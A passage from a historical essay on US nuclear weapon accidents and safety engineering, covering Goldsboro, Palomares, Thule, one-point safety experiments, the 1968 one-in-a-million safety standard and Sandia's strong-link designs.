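| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", contacts open |
| X-unit | Not charged | Not charged |

According to Bickelman, Bomb 2 did not complete its sequence because the arm/safe switch was at "safe" when the bomb left the aircraft and because the bomb hit the ground before the timer could finish. Only the switch was a safeguard against an accidental release. The timer was meant to give the bomber time to get away, and it stopped early because the bomb happened to come loose close to the ground.

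The second stage of Bomb 2, which contained uranium, is still in the ground, deeper than the diggers could reach. By February they had dug a hole 42 feet deep and 200 feet across that kept flooding. Hansen gives the stage's estimated depth as about 180 feet. The Air Force bought an easement over the land to stop anyone from digging there.

### A modification that had not reached the bombs

Sandia already had a modification for the Mark 39, called Alt 197, that would have helped. It replaced the arm/safe switch with one that also kept the low-voltage battery from firing while the switch was at "safe", so the bomb would no longer need the safing pins or their lanyards. The Atomic Energy Commission and the military had approved it in January 1960, a year before the crash, but technicians hadn't fitted it to either bomb.

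De Montmollin and Hoagland, two Sandia engineers who analysed the recovered parts, recommended quickly making the modification to every bomb of this family on airborne alert. The Air Force took the unmodified bombs off duty and stored them until technicians had done the work. Stevens wrote that, as far as he knew, no one in the nuclear safety community had a procedure for checking whether such modifications reached the weapons on time. Safety reviewers would eventually notice a delay, but often years later.

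The modification also made the bomb depend more on one switch. A few weeks after Goldsboro, a B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, with modified Mark 39 bombs aboard. The low-voltage battery in one of them fired even though its new switch was at "safe". Investigators thought a short circuit in a cable had probably carried the generator's pulse around the switch.

### One switch left, by most counts

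Parker Jones, who supervised a nuclear safety division at Sandia, reassessed the accident in 1969 while correcting errors in a popular account of it. He counted four safety devices on the bomb and found that three had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). The fourth, he wrote, was "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He judged that the Mark 39 Mod 2 "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert (WWNO, 2013). He thought it credible that an aircraft breaking up could short a live wire to the bomb's arming line, and wrote that the bomb could then have produced a nuclear explosion.

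Others reached different totals. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote that each bomb had six interlocks and that the fall had set off five. *Brush with Catastrophe?* compares his claim with the views of other experts. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, said he had seen a classified document that supported Lapp. Schroeer, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, doubted that either bomb could have gone off. Robert McNamara said in 1983 that the bomb had completed six of seven steps. Hansen, who worked from official letters and Sandia's analysis, counted three of four, as Jones did.

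The totals vary because people grouped the parts differently. The generator, the batteries and the timer can count as separate barriers or as a single arming system. Lapp, McNamara, Jones and Hansen still agreed that one barrier was left. The important number is the chance that the last switch would also have closed, and their fractions don't measure it. Five of six interlocks, for example, doesn't mean that the bomb was 83% of the way to exploding.

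The other devices worked properly, so it is also a little misleading to say that they failed. Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally. The pressure switch closed because the bomb had fallen, and the timer ran because the generator had started it. These devices gave no protection because all they required was a falling bomb. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) published a film that Sandia made for its own staff, in which an engineer acknowledged that some people could say the bomb worked as designed, and others that every switch but one had operated.

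### What Maggelet disputes

In *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation* (2013), Michael Maggelet, who compiled the longer list of accidents with James Oskins, asked how close the bomb had come to a nuclear explosion and answered, "Not at all." He disagrees with Jones partly about the facts and partly about what to count.

Accounts differ on the role of the pressure switch in Bomb 1. Maggelet wrote that three switches had blocked the current: the arm/safe switch, the pressure switch (which he calls the trajectory arm switch) and the high-voltage safing switch. But Bickelman and Hansen's sources found all of the pressure switch's contacts closed, so it had stopped blocking current before the bomb landed.

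Everyone agrees that the high-voltage safing switch was at "safe". Maggelet counts it as another barrier, and it could have been one against some faults, such as a short circuit that brought high voltage towards the X-unit by another route. But it could not have protected the bomb if the arm/safe switch itself had gone to "arm", because the low-voltage battery would then have turned the safing switch too. The two switches therefore amount to one safeguard on the question that concerned Jones.

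Maggelet also counted at least 19 checklist steps that the crew had to complete, from two positions in the aircraft, before they could pre-arm and drop a bomb. These steps protect against a confused or reckless crew member. In the crash, however, the crew had already left when the break-up released the bombs. The uncompleted steps mattered only because nobody had sent the arming voltage, so the arm/safe switch was still at "safe". Listing the steps and the switch as separate protections would therefore count the same protection twice.

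The two sides also concentrated on different bombs. Maggelet called Bomb 2 "the object of the Goldsboro controversy" and correctly pointed out that it couldn't have exploded because its high-voltage battery had never fired. But Bomb 1 came closer to exploding, because its battery did fire. The National Security Archive made the same mistake when it published Sandia's analysis in June 2014, and corrected it after hearing from Eric Schlosser.

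Their most important factual disagreement is about how often such switches armed by mistake. In the Sandia film, an engineer said there had been "some 30-some incidents" of ready/safe switches being operated inadvertently, and that it was fortunate that the Goldsboro bombs had not had the same problem. Maggelet, replying to a reader who raised Jones's memorandum, put the number at about three dozen. He blamed short circuits from connector pins that loading crews had smashed, faults in the aircraft's control equipment, and crew members who operated the controls by accident. But he said he knew of no case involving the model of switch in the Goldsboro bombs. He also objected to calling these bombs armed, since only the switch had moved and none had a charged X-unit.

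If Maggelet is right about the model, the Goldsboro switch may have been better than others of its kind. But both models needed 28 volts to turn, and he doesn't explain why a short circuit could operate one model and not the other. He wrote that the voltage had to last for a certain time and supply enough current, and that the bomb's own batteries could not turn the switch. The danger Jones described therefore lasted only from the start of the break-up until the cable between Bomb 1 and the aircraft parted, because the aircraft's power could no longer reach the switch after that.

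Neither man could estimate the probability of a short circuit in that interval. Calculating it from the thirty-odd cases would require a count of all the times crews loaded, tested and flew bombs without trouble, and ordinary handling is a poor guide to how wiring behaves in an aircraft that is breaking apart.

At a meeting with State Department officials in January 1963, McNamara said that in crashes in North Carolina and Texas, "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion, according to notes that Wellerstein quotes. Bickelman's report mentions no such wires, and McNamara may have been simplifying the engineers' concern about short circuits. Maggelet's "not at all" is correct for a bomb whose switch is open, but McNamara and Jones were asking how easily the switch could have closed, which is a better question for judging the safeguard.

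### Four bombs and a loose nut

In 1962, a stray voltage armed four Mark 28 hydrogen bombs even though no aircraft had crashed. The bombs, mounted together as a single package, had been on quick-reaction alert at an overseas base, ready for an aircraft to take off with them at short notice. After handlers unloaded the package, they found the ready/safe switch in every bomb at "arm".

Paul Souder, who worked in Stevens's division at Sandia, spent seven months finding the cause. A nut had come loose inside one of the aircraft's junction boxes, where cables meet, and had connected the bombs' arming line to the heating circuit for an obsolete radar that nobody used any more. Power from that circuit went straight to the arming line, bypassing the T-249.

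Locking or sealing the T-249 would have made no difference, because current could have reached the bombs further along the wiring while the switch stayed at "safe" with its seal unbroken. The fixes Carlson had discussed in 1959 made it harder for a person to send the arming signal, but they did not protect against a signal that arose without anyone operating the switch.

The four bombs are also a clear example of a common-cause failure. They shared a junction box, so a single fault could arm them all, and the chance of that was about the same as the chance of one loose nut in the wrong place. If the failures had been independent, and each switch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of arming by mistake during a period of alert, the chance of all four arming would have been one in a trillion.

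The Defense Department didn't count this as an accident, so it didn't have to send a response team. Souder's investigation went ahead because Stevens supported it in his other role, where he was responsible for the equipment that controlled bombs from the aircraft. Without the investigation, the technicians might have reset the switches and sent the aircraft back on alert with the nut still loose.

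The case is limited as evidence about Goldsboro for two reasons. Stevens called the Mark 28's switches high-voltage ready/safe switches, whereas the Goldsboro bombs had a low-voltage one, so the switches were different models. The Mark 28 bombs had also not fallen, so the remaining steps in their arming sequence would still have had to happen before they could explode.

Stray connections were a familiar problem to the engineers. Stevens recalled that bent pins in electrical connectors had been especially troublesome on the B57, another bomb of the period. In a 1963 design guide, two of his colleagues, Al Mandell and Stan Spray, reviewed 14 anomalies, accidents and other mishaps. They traced six to design errors, three to random circuit failures, two to procedural errors and two to accidents, and left one unexplained. The sample is tiny, but most of the cases began with a weakness in the equipment.

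### A safing device that radio waves could set off

Also in 1962, Sandia found a weakness that hadn't yet caused any known incident with a nuclear weapon. The Navy had reported rocket motors firing on a non-nuclear missile attached to an aircraft on a carrier's flight deck. Engineers were already studying whether radio and radar transmissions could induce enough current in a weapon's wiring to fire small electrically triggered explosive devices. Some of these operated switches in nuclear weapons, so Sandia urgently searched the whole stockpile for any that could contribute to a nuclear detonation.

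They found one in the Mark 27 bomb, where an explosive device of this kind was the main safing device between the high-voltage batteries and the X-unit. If a nearby transmitter had set it off while the bomb was on a ship, it would have removed that barrier. The batteries would still have had to fire before the X-unit could charge, so setting off the device would not have been enough to explode the bomb.

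The Mark 27 bombs were immediately withdrawn from duty and put into a safe storage configuration while engineers replaced the device with a relay that radio energy would not operate. Stevens was proud that the designers had found the fault themselves instead of waiting for the military to report a failure. His pride seems justified, and the search is good evidence that Sandia's engineers could correct a faulty safeguard before an accident exposed the fault. Until they looked, though, the Mark 27 had a defective safeguard that the absence of accidental detonations had not revealed.

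### An armed switch in a falling bomb

At Goldsboro, Bomb 1 completed its fall with the arm/safe switch open. Richard Brodie concluded in Sandia's 1987 safety review that if the switch had operated inadvertently before the break-up, there would have been a nuclear detonation. In the 1962 case, the switches were armed in four Mark 28 bombs that had not fallen. The Mark 28 had its own arming sequence and might have stopped at a different point, so we can't assume that those bombs would have exploded in a similar crash. But they show that a switch could already be at "arm" when a flight began, without anyone in the cockpit having touched a control.

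A crash could itself arm the switch, because a break-up tears apart the wiring that carries 28 volts around the aircraft. Suppose one flight in 100,000 ended in a break-up like Goldsboro, and one bomb in 10,000 had an armed switch at any given moment. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be one in a billion for each bomb on each flight. But if the break-up can arm the switch, the chance of an armed switch during a break-up might be one in 100 or one in ten, which would make the combined risk a hundred or a thousand times higher.

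These figures are invented, and nobody had the data to replace them with real ones. When Sandia's engineers stepped up their study of how existing weapons would behave in accidents, they gave priority to those carried by aircraft. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* gives the frequency of ready/safe switch incidents as one of the reasons. In newer bombs, strong links replaced the switches that closed on a plain 28-volt signal.

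## Explosives that detonated without a nuclear yield: Palomares and Thule

An open arm/safe switch keeps electric current away from a bomb's detonators, but hitting the ground hard enough can still set off the high explosive directly. That happened to complete hydrogen bombs at Palomares, Spain, in January 1966, and apparently again near Thule, Greenland, two years later. Both accidents scattered plutonium without producing a nuclear yield. One-point safety was the safeguard that mattered, and Los Alamos had discovered only in 1959 that several weapons already in service might not have it.

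### Eight bombs in two crashes

At Palomares, a B-52 collided with its tanker during a routine high-altitude refuelling. Both aircraft crashed, and four of the eleven crew members survived. The B-52 was carrying four bombs. Searchers found one on land, and the Navy raised another from the sea on 7 April after a long search. Sandia engineers helped by calculating where that bomb had probably fallen. The other two hit the ground and their high explosive detonated. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of slightly contaminated soil and vegetation.

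*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt 1987), a Los Alamos history of the laboratory's safety work, mentions only one detonation at Palomares, but Stevens and Weaver both give two. Two is probably right, because one of Stevens's colleagues at Sandia went to Spain with the Air Force's response team.

The second B-52 crashed on 21 January 1968 while approaching the base at Thule, hitting the sea ice about seven miles from the runway and burning. All four of its bombs were destroyed. Weaver attributes this to fire, while Stevens wrote that high explosive detonated and contaminated the ice with plutonium. Neither says how many of the bombs had their high explosive detonate. Over four months, crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water along with the wreckage, and American scientists negotiated with Danish officials over how clean the site had to be.

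The two crashes therefore involved at least two detonations around a complete core, and six if all four bombs at Thule detonated. The crash at Dyess Air Force Base in November 1958 adds one more, in a bomb that presumably had its core inside. According to *One-point safe criterion*, an article on the wiki Citizendium, a Thor missile carrying the warhead for a 1962 nuclear test went off course, and demolition charges on board destroyed it without a nuclear yield. Those charges were part of the plan for a failed launch, so this case is weaker evidence about uncontrolled crashes.

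Unlike the Mars Bluff bomb, the bombs at Palomares had cores, so the lack of a nuclear yield is evidence about two safeguards. The firing circuits can't have sent current to all the detonators together, because that would have caused a full nuclear explosion. The explosions that the impact set off also didn't compress the cores enough for a significant chain reaction.

One-point safety does not prevent the spread of plutonium. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned of this in 1958, according to the National Security Archive. He expected a detonation in a crash to scatter plutonium beyond the area the explosive itself endangered, perhaps forcing an evacuation and a clean-up. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder estimated in his 1991 report to Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, that a detonation typically contaminates an area a hundred times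 larger than a fire alone does, because it turns most of the plutonium into fine particles that the wind can carry.

### Why an explosion that starts at one point usually fails

When all the detonators fire together, the shock wave squeezes the core from all sides and makes it denser. A neutron is then more likely to strike another nucleus before it escapes, so the chain reaction grows.

Suppose a falling bomb strikes a rock and its explosive detonates only at the point of impact. Detonation travels through a typical military explosive at about 8 kilometres a second, so it takes roughly 60 microseconds to reach the far side, half a metre away. By then the shock from the near side has hit the core. The shock dents the core and pushes it sideways, and the bomb blows apart before the whole core can be compressed.

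Some of the core still gets squeezed. Whether that part becomes supercritical depends on how much fissile material there is, how it is arranged and where the detonation began. A core that is already nearly critical needs little compression to become supercritical. Designers therefore have to make each weapon one-point safe, for instance by limiting the fissile material or changing its arrangement, and they can get it wrong.

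The problem became harder in the mid-1950s, when designers began to use boosting in the first stage of hydrogen bombs. A boosted weapon contains a little deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse during the explosion and release neutrons that cause much more fission. This let designers build smaller, lighter weapons, but these often had no room for a mechanism to keep the core away from the explosive, so they had to be safe with the core in place. Boosting adds little to the danger from a weak chain reaction because, as Thorn and Westervelt explain, it starts only after fission has released considerable energy.

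### Four weapons in doubt

In the 1950s, neither computers nor physical models were good enough to predict what a one-point detonation would do, so designers had to carry out a nuclear test. They set off the high explosive at one point and measured the yield, which was close to zero if the design was safe and could equal tons of explosive if it wasn't. Of 29 Los Alamos tests of boosted designs in the 1955, 1956 and 1957 series, more than a third were safety tests. Citizendium puts the yield of one 1957 test, Pascal-A, at 55 tons, about 30,000 times the four pounds that American rules later allowed.

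Before suspending nuclear testing on 31 October 1958, the United States devoted almost all of its last test series to one-point safety. Some designs seemed to pass and others failed, and nobody yet understood why. The United States went ahead with producing and deploying some of the designs that seemed safe.

During the suspension, the Los Alamos designers had time to review the puzzling results. In June 1959 two of them, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that a weapon's safety seemed to depend critically on exactly where the detonation started. This explained some of the failed tests, but it also cast doubt on the successful ones, since a design that was safe when detonated at the point the testers had chosen could be unsafe at another. Osborne and Sayer warned that several systems in the stockpile, or about to enter it, "may not be one-point safe".

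The doubts covered four weapon systems that entered service in 1958. The military stopped producing some of them and severely restricted how crews could handle them. One remedy was mechanical safing, in which a device physically prevents the core from compressing properly until someone arms the weapon. Los Alamos considered this very undesirable, and it wasn't feasible for some important weapons. The other remedy was to redesign the weapons, but that seemed to require nuclear tests, which the country had just given up.

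Los Alamos found a way around this with what it called hydronuclear experiments. Engineers used real high explosive, usually arranged as in the weapon, but with far less fissile material. They detonated it at one point, measured the nuclear reaction and repeated the experiment with slightly more material. They planned to stop as soon as they could measure the effect they needed, well before a nuclear explosion was possible.

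This works because a chain reaction can be detected before it becomes self-sustaining. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, every chain eventually dies out, and in the simplest treatment one initial fission leads to 1/(1 − *k*) fissions in total, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. The scientists watched this total grow as they added material, which let them judge how close a one-point detonation would bring the real weapon to a runaway reaction.

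President Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that none would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. His government decided that they did not count as nuclear weapon tests under the suspension. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had insisted that the President know their full implications, whether or not the experiments were announced.

The first experiment took place on 12 January 1960, and eight more followed by 11 February. The team then ran a second series on the same weapon with a different starting point, before moving on to another weapon in the stockpile. By 1 April it had answered the most urgent questions, and no experiment had released energy equivalent to more than about a thousandth of a pound of explosive. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments before the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the largest release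 was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound. Livermore, the second American design laboratory, did a smaller number in Nevada.

The results led to a safer version of the first weapon. Los Alamos had already tested that version at full yield before the suspension, so it knew the weapon would still work. Technicians could modify the weapons in service, and factories could change those not yet built. For another weapon, which was about to enter production, the results were "notably discouraging". The experiments showed how to make it one-point safe, but nobody knew whether the safe version would explode properly when used. The weapon had to wait until well after nuclear testing resumed, and it then took a long series of tests to produce a design that was both safe and adequate.

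This episode shows a laboratory finding and correcting its own mistake, much as Sandia did with the Mark 27, but also that the record before the correction depended partly on luck. The four suspect systems entered service in 1958, and the first experiments didn't begin until 1960. In between, safety depended on no accident setting off the explosive at a bad point. The crash at Dyess came seven months before Osborne and Sayer's warning. If the bomb's core was inside, any confidence its designers had in its one-point safety came from testing they would soon have reason to doubt.

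### From four pounds to one in a million

In the mid-1960s, weapons were required to produce no more than four pounds of nuclear yield if their high explosive detonated by any means other than the normal arming and firing signals. Read literally, this requirement covered explosions that started at several points as well as at one. It did not specify an acceptable probability of exceeding the limit, but people generally understood it to be one in a million.

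Los Alamos had concentrated on detonations that began at the outer surface of the explosive, where fragments or the heat of a fire would act first. Around 1967 it emerged that a detonation starting at one particular point had about a one in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. Stevens described how this could still seem acceptable. If the chance of an accidental detonation starting at that point was also about one in 1,000, the combined chance was one in a million.

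Stevens distrusted this kind of multiplication because errors in the separate estimates carry through to the answer. If both estimates were ten times too low, the true combined chance would be one in 10,000. The estimate of where a detonation would start was especially uncertain because it depended on how aircraft crash and what their bombs hit.

A new wording, sent on 3 April 1968, ruled out this argument. It required that, if the high explosive detonated at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million. A design with a one-in-1,000 chance of such a yield from any single point would not meet the requirement, however unlikely a detonation at that point was. The new rule was stricter about single points but no longer covered detonations that start at more than one point. Both Palomares and Thule happened before it came into force.

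No laboratory could check the figure by exploding a million bombs. A nuclear test shows what happened when one weapon was set off at one point, and a hydronuclear series shows how close a design comes to a chain reaction. Designers need calculations to extend those results to untested points and to small differences between weapons, so the figure depends on the quality of the models as well as on the tests.

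The rules also require weapons to be inherently one-point safe, meaning they must meet the limit without mechanical safing. In 1967 Livermore was preparing a nuclear device for Project Gasbuggy, an attempt to free natural gas from rock in New Mexico. The device's first stage was not one-point safe and relied on mechanical safing, which Livermore proposed to remove before lowering the device down the hole. Bob Reed, Sandia's member of the safety study group, objected. Livermore's test director attacked him personally and tried to have him removed from such groups, but Reed prevailed, and the test was delayed until engineers could remove the safing underground.

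Kidder thought the inherent-safety rule might need changing. A weapon that is one-point safe but has no mechanical safing could still produce a large nuclear yield if its explosive detonated almost simultaneously at or near all the detonators. Mechanical safing could prevent that, so a weapon that has it might be safer overall even if its basic design failed the one-point test.

### How much the detonations prove

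Thorn and Westervelt credited the 1960 experiments with reducing the danger at Palomares. They estimated that the same bombs without the modification would have been over a thousand times more likely to produce a significant nuclear yield. The comparison deserves some caution because they gave no absolute figures and were arguing that a country with nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble if it stops testing them.

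Even if it is right, the outcome at Palomares is very weak evidence that the modification worked. Suppose each modified bomb had a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield and each old one had a one-in-1,000 chance. Two of the old bombs would still have detonated without a nuclear yield about 998 times out of 1,000. The main evidence comes from the experiments.

Palomares is nevertheless the best evidence in the accident record that engineering, not luck, prevented a nuclear explosion. At Goldsboro, the last switch stayed open because no stray voltage had reached it, and similar switches had closed by mistake elsewhere. One-point safety depends instead on the amount and arrangement of material inside the weapon, which a loose nut or a crossed wire can't change. Years before the crash, Los Alamos had identified the hazard of an impact setting off the high explosive, found a fault, corrected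 it and checked the correction. An impact did set off the high explosive at Palomares, and the cores behaved as the experiments had indicated.

The evidence from Thule is weaker. If its bombs mostly burned, they tested one-point safety less than the number of weapons suggests. If all four detonated, the two accidents still provide only six detonations, too few to distinguish a one in 1,000 chance of a nuclear yield from one in a million. Those detonations also began at no more than a handful of starting points, and the discovery of 1959 was that a nuclear yield could depend on the starting point.

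A crash could also start a detonation at more than one point. A bomb could hit two rocks, or fragments from another explosion could strike it in several places. Two random points would still be far from the precise pattern that the detonators produce, but one-point tests don't show how a weapon behaves between a single point and that full pattern. The results also apply only to the designs involved, and the weapon that did badly in the 1960 experiments shows that success with one design didn't guarantee success with the next.

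### The end of airborne alert

After Palomares, an Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller recommended considering mechanical safing for nuclear weapons. If a study showed that it was feasible, the plan was to add it to all existing and future nuclear bombs. Livermore proposed a design in December 1966. Jack Howard of Sandia urged Teller to think carefully, because the proposal would combine protection against accidents with protection against unauthorised use, and existing policy kept the two separate.

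The more immediate change was to airborne alert, which the Air Force cut back after Palomares and ended after Thule. Weaver dates the cancellation to the day after the Thule crash. The accidents were only part of the reason. Reese also cites the rising cost of keeping bombers in the air and the arrival of intercontinental missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. Stevens gives cost and the growing role of missiles as the supposed reasons for the first cut, which suggests he wasn't entirely convinced.

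The risk of a nuclear yield from a crash is the number of flights with nuclear weapons multiplied by the chance that a flight crashes, the chance that the crash detonates a bomb's high explosive, and the chance that the detonation causes a nuclear yield. Ending airborne alert greatly reduced the number of flights, while one-point safety reduces the chance that a detonation causes a nuclear yield. The same bomb would have been no safer in a crash in 1969 than in 1967, but far fewer flights carried nuclear weapons by then.

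Some bombers remained on alert on the ground, where fire was still a danger, but only one accident on the official list came after the spring of 1968. Kidder calculated that 84% of American nuclear weapon accidents had involved aircraft, so grounding the alert bombers probably explains a good part of the decline. The decline is therefore better evidence that the Air Force was exposing fewer weapons to crashes than that the weapons had become safer.

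## The one-in-a-million standard and the weapons that could not be shown to meet it

Grounding the alert bombers exposed fewer weapons to crashes, but American officials still had to decide how safe a weapon should be in an accident. In March 1968, less than two months after Thule, they set a limit of one in a million on the chance that, in any one accident, a weapon's components would malfunction and cause a nuclear detonation. Sandia's engineers then began burning and crushing weapon parts to see how they behaved. Within a few years, they concluded that they could not show the existing weapons met the limit.

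### A rate borrowed from natural disasters

Army analysts made the first known attempt to set a limit on the rate of accidental nuclear explosions in a 1955 study. They assigned each major American catastrophe of the previous 50 years an equivalent nuclear yield, based on deaths and property damage, and plotted how often disasters of each size had occurred. They reasoned that since the country had survived these disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate.

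Most of what is known about the 1955 study comes from a report that built on it, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957). People often call this a Sandia report, but military staff at Sandia Base wrote it, not engineers at the Sandia laboratory. Martin Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* works out how the report's figures fit together. Hellman, a Stanford professor who studies the risk of nuclear war, never found the 1955 study and asked for a copy in a post for the Federation of American Scientists.

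The peacetime limits depended on the weapon's explosive energy. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

| Yield of the weapon | Acceptable accidental detonations per year | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1–10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | over 99.9% |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 3 in 10,000 | 99.7% |
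| 10–100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 98% |
| 1–10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 92% |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 61% |

Hellman found that the allowed accident rates are roughly inversely proportional to the area a weapon would destroy. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the two-thirds power. Reducing a bomb's yield to a tenth divides the area by about 4.6 and multiplies the accident rate allowed in the table by about the same factor. Together, the rates allow one accidental nuclear detonation about every 17 years, most probably of a weapon smaller than a kiloton.

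Hellman took the result as a sign of sloppy work. Natural disasters kill roughly 500 Americans a year. For a one-in-100,000 annual chance to produce the same average toll, the largest bombs would have to kill 50 million people each time, about a third of the population in the 1950s. But according to the 1957 report, only the wartime limits matched the natural disaster rate. The peacetime limits were about a tenth of it, which reduces his 50 million to 5 million. The 1955 study had also matched disasters by size, so it's misleading to compare the toll from one huge bomb with the total from many storms and floods.

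The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project had better objections to its own method. Its staff wrote that people tend to treat an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would blame the military and scientists for a nuclear accident. Unlike a tornado that killed as many people, an accidental explosion might also look like an attack and lead to retaliation, or tempt an enemy to strike while the country was in confusion.

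The staff thought that the 61% in the last row was too low and recommended a stricter goal for all weapons, which was that each should have less than a one-in-10-million chance of detonating by accident during its whole time in the stockpile, from any cause, including human error and sabotage. They assumed, based on "educated guesses", that component failures would account for only about a tenth of the risk and human error for most of the rest.

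They also allowed an exception if the goal made a weapon of more than 10 kilotons militarily unusable. Such a weapon could have a one-in-50,000 chance of detonating by accident while it was ready for use, 200 times the goal. This looser limit covered weapons loaded on aircraft, which were the most likely to be in a crash. The staff justified it partly by assuming that only a tenth of the stockpile would be ready at any time, and warned that new ways of operating could make that assumption wrong. The bomber alerts of the following years were one such change.

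### What Walske's numbers meant

By 1967 the requirements for a new weapon typically limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation from random component failure to one in a million. Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which linked the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission. He noticed that the figure had no unit. Stevens recalled that it could apply to one weapon, one type of weapon or the entire stockpile, and to a year or a lifetime.

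Walske worked through one reading. If each weapon had a one-in-a-million chance of detonating by accident, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the national risk was

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100.

No one in authority could accept a one-in-100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. In discussions with Sandia, Walske learned that its designers had meant the one-in-a-million figure to apply to one weapon in one accident. Since most weapons would never be in an accident, ordinary storage and handling needed a separate, much lower limit. They settled on one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. For 10,000 weapons, that is a one-in-100,000 chance, which Stevens called "probably an acceptable level of risk".

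Walske issued the standard on 14 March 1968. Before launch, the probability that malfunctioning components would cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- **in normal environments**, one in a billion per warhead lifetime;
- **in abnormal environments**, one in a million per warhead exposure or accident.

Normal environments are the expected conditions of storage and use, where the weapon must remain fully reliable. In an abnormal environment, such as a crash or a fire, it no longer has to work, but it must not explode. For a bomb, the limits apply until it receives the signal that prepares it for arming. The National Security Archive describes the standard as an annual risk of one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more, but Walske's letter contains no annual limit.

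The one in 100,000 figure covers only the part of the standard for normal conditions. Accidents add to that risk, probably by a larger amount. If all 1,200 weapons in Sandia's count of accidents and incidents from 1950 to 1968 had gone through abnormal environments, and each had exactly met the one-in-a-million limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation in that period would have been about one in 800. Most of the events were much milder, so one in 800 is a high estimate, but the national risk could still have been well above one in 100,000 even if every weapon met the standard.

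The wording also left out some dangers. It covered malfunctioning components but not a crew member arming a bomb by mistake. It assumed that the weapon received only specified signals, such as those for monitoring. Read literally, it therefore did not cover a stray arming voltage from the aircraft, like the one that had armed four Mark 28 bombs in 1962.

Walske told the Atomic Energy Commission that, based on informal discussions with its staff and the laboratories, he did not expect the standard to slow weapons development or make it more expensive. That would make sense if the designers thought their weapons already met the standard.

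### Insulation that conducts electricity

Sandia put Stevens in charge of a new nuclear safety department in July 1968. He thought of the job as a bet with his vice president, Jack Howard. If his half-dozen engineers couldn't find a way to make weapons safer by orders of magnitude, Howard could break up the department and send them back to development work.

One approach was to calculate the risk. Stevens had watched contractors break an accident into a long chain of failures, estimate a probability for each and multiply them together. They often got figures of one in ten billion or less, and he knew that nobody had the data to support them. His colleagues looked for such data. In 1969 Carl Carlson examined what the history of weapon operations implied about the risk of a detonation, and Tom Brumleve, at Sandia's Livermore branch, wanted to collect results from routine tests of weapon components.

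Analyzing the circuit of an imaginary electric stove helped persuade Stevens that calculation wouldn't be enough. His staff gave the stove switches like those in early nuclear weapons, and drawing a stove instead of a weapon let them avoid classifying the diagram as secret. They used Sandia's fastest scientific computer to look for every combination of faults that could make the circuit unsafe, but preliminary runs suggested there were far more than anyone could examine. A weapon in a crash would be even harder to analyze, because the crash could create connections that weren't on the diagram.

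Between 1969 and 1972, the department and Sandia's materials specialists studied how this happened in severe conditions such as fires. They started with simple samples, such as the plastic coatings on copper wires, and moved on to circuit boards encased in protective plastic. They at first hoped to write a handbook that would let designers predict how each material would behave, but they found that every encasing plastic they tested could char and cause short circuits over some range of temperature and time.

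Plastic insulation normally keeps electricity in the wires. If it gets hot enough without oxygen to burn it away, it breaks down into carbon-rich char, which conducts. A fire could therefore connect parts of a circuit that the designer had separated, perhaps including a live battery line and a line leading towards the detonators. Earlier designers had counted on heat to break circuits, but the tests showed that it could also create new ones in places nobody could predict.

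In one test, the engineers ran a very high current through the ground circuit of a board from the warhead for the Walleye guided bomb, which had just gone into production. The current charred the plastic and splattered metal across the board, leaving unintended conductive paths. Sandia's managers urged the government to stop production and recall the roughly five units already made, and the designers added fuses to limit the current.

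The findings soon caused trouble for the Army too. In 1972 its safety committee concluded that the electrical equipment for two new anti-missile systems, Sprint and Spartan, could not be relied on to prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident. The Army's project office appealed to Walske with its own probability estimate. Walske asked whether anyone could support the number. Stevens answered that it might be valid in normal conditions, but nobody could predict how the hardware would behave in an accident. Stevens recalled that Walske grimaced when the committee's chairman objected that his group didn't use Walske's numerical standards at all.

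Walske ordered a special review, and one of Stevens's engineers found that a single short circuit from a large generator could burn through a safety switch and trigger the Sprint missile's launch circuits. Designers could fix that fault but couldn't correct some others in time, so the Army prohibited connecting the warhead until the missile was about to go into its silo. The rule was inconvenient, but it meant nobody had to calculate how the circuits would behave before then.

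### Strong links and weak links

Stevens wanted a design that didn't depend on predicting every fault. He imagined putting the safety hardware on a table, stating how it would behave in an accident and inviting sceptics to prove him wrong. By mid-1969 his group, led by the engineer Stan Spray, had the basic idea of protecting a small region around the parts that could fire the detonators. Safety would depend on only a few components, so they wouldn't have to make all the wiring safe.

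The resulting system, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, became standard for new weapons at about the time the charring tests ended. Raymond Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, explained it through three principles:

1. **Isolation.** A metal barrier keeps electricity away from the parts needed for a detonation. The only intended way through is by way of strong links, switches built to stay open in a crash or a fire.
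2. **Incompatibility.** A strong link closes only on a signal unlike anything an accident would produce.
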